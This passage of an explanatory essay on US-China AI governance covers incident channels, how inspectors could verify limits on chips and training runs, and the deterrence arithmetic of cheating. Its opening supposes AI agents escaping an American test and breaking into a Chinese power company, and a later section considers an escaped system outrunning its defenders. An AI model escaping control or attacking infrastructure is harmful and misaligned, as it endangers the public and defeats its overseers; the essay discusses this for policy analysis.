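The incident channel could still be worth having, because both sides can gain from it without trusting each other much. Suppose AI agents escape from an American test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might think the US government ordered the attack. A text from Tsinghua University warns that rivals could easily misinterpret such incidents as intentional escalation. A quick warning from Washington might not convince Beijing, especially if the American government had attacked Chinese networks before, but it would give Chinese officials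 a claim they could check before they retaliated. The Tsinghua text also argues that neither country would benefit if AI helped small groups misuse biology.

### What could inspectors check?

A limit on AI that slowed both countries would need more than a telephone line. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how states could check whether others were keeping such agreements. Much of this work concentrates on computing hardware, because training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips, and those are much easier to find than an idea or a piece of code. The limits below run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

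| Limit | How a rival could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | A country could spread its chips over many small sites |
| Number of advanced chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, spot checks | Smuggling and secret production |
| Size of training runs | Developers' records, monitoring devices, re-running samples | Inspectors need access to secret work |
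| Research on better methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | Researchers can work almost anywhere |
| Human control of weapons | Inspection of weapons and exercises | New software can remove the human overnight |

A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and takes many months to build, so it is hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

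To check the training, inspectors could ask a developer to save a copy of its model at regular intervals. They would then repeat the calculations for randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether each saved copy leads to the next. If the developer had falsified 1% of a long run, checking 100 stretches would catch it about 63% of the time, and checking 300 about 95% of the time. This works only for runs that the developer has declared. It also requires a place where the inspectors can repeat the work without being able to steal the model, and two hostile governments would both have to trust the equipment there.

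A limit on computing power can also weaken as AI methods improve. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After three years, a developer would need only an eighth of the original computing power, so it could build a system the limit was meant to prevent while staying under the limit. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and they might argue each time.

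The 1963 negotiators dealt with a similar difficulty by banning only the tests they could detect. An equivalent AI agreement would limit the largest training runs and leave out smaller ones, research on methods, and most ordinary use. That might work if the most dangerous systems need the most computing power. If a few thousand chips became enough to train such systems, much of the danger would fall outside the agreement.

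Washington and Beijing have so far done almost the opposite. Of their 2026 agreements, only the Shenzhen understanding could restrict a weapon, and it concerns the last limit in the table. An inspector could see a soldier approve every strike in an exercise and still not know whether the army would drop the approval step in a war.

### Who would gain from slowing down?

Arithmetic supports Beijing's suspicion that a slower pace would preserve the American lead. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both countries halve their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but China needs twelve months instead of six to reach the level the United States had when the slowdown began.

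A common ceiling would instead erase the American lead. If both countries agreed to build nothing more capable than the best current American model, China would catch up within months. China would therefore prefer a ceiling and the United States would prefer an equal slowdown, even if both would rather have either one than an unrestrained race.

This is a dispute over how to divide a gain, so it is not zero-sum. The two governments could compromise on a ceiling that rises on a schedule, for example, just as Grieco's states could save an unequal deal by transferring part of the gain. But agreeing on how much a month of AI progress is worth would be harder than dividing 22 units in an example.

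American policy on chips adds to the suspicion. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said on his return that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that this had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. Washington sees these positions as consistent, but Beijing may see a country that offers rules while holding its rival back. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that fairness between the two countries meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, published by the Los Angeles Times in a supplement from Chinese state media.

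China's nuclear history suggests that a country that is behind may accept limits more readily once it has most of what it wanted. China rejected the test ban in 1963, when it had no bomb. In 1996, after 45 tests, it stopped testing and signed a treaty against all nuclear explosions. If AI follows the same course, an agreement may become easier as China catches up. However, the race models suggest that both sides are also most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

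### How good does the checking have to be?

American officials have their own reason for doubt, because some rivals have broken agreements that were hard to check. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. The thefts seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Chinese officials could reply that the United States has also left several agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

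Inspections don't have to catch every violation to prevent cheating. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *l* if the other side catches it, compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating then fails to pay if

chance of getting caught > *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

If *g* is 10 and *l* is 20, inspectors need to catch only a third of violations. If *g* is 1,000, because a secret project could bring lasting dominance, they need to catch 98%. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes an agreement much harder to secure, even if both governments want one. The two sides in 1963 could tolerate some doubt because no single secret test would have let either dominate the other.

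The speed of detection also matters. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after two months, and the run needs a year to produce anything dangerous, the other state has ten months to respond. If automated research cut that year to six weeks, the same inspectors would discover it too late. An agreement might therefore have to start well before AI takes over most AI research.

### Preparing for the failure of an agreement

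Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy does not require China's agreement. It relies on a more resilient AI industry and on defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They take the Cold War as their model and look at what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to leave later American leaders as many options as possible.

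Unlike a treaty, this approach still protects the United States if China cheats. Power and water companies that repair their software quickly are safer from criminals as well as foreign armies. If a rival's breakthrough would no longer be fatal, an American president would have less reason to rush a dangerous system into use or bomb a Chinese data centre.

However, the strategy does not limit the pace of AI development, so it would do little to prevent a developer in either country from losing control of a system. Backup power and better cyber defences might contain a weak system that had escaped, but probably not one much more capable than the people defending against it. The new defences could also worsen the security dilemma, because a shield that stopped most AI-guided missiles would make it safer for the United States to attack China.

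Preparation of this kind could make an agreement less necessary and also easier to reach. If American defences meant that China could gain 40 from a secret project instead of 1,000, inspectors would need to catch only 67% of violations instead of 98%. Chinese defences would likewise reduce what the United States could gain from a secret project, so each country has some interest in the other being able to survive coming second.
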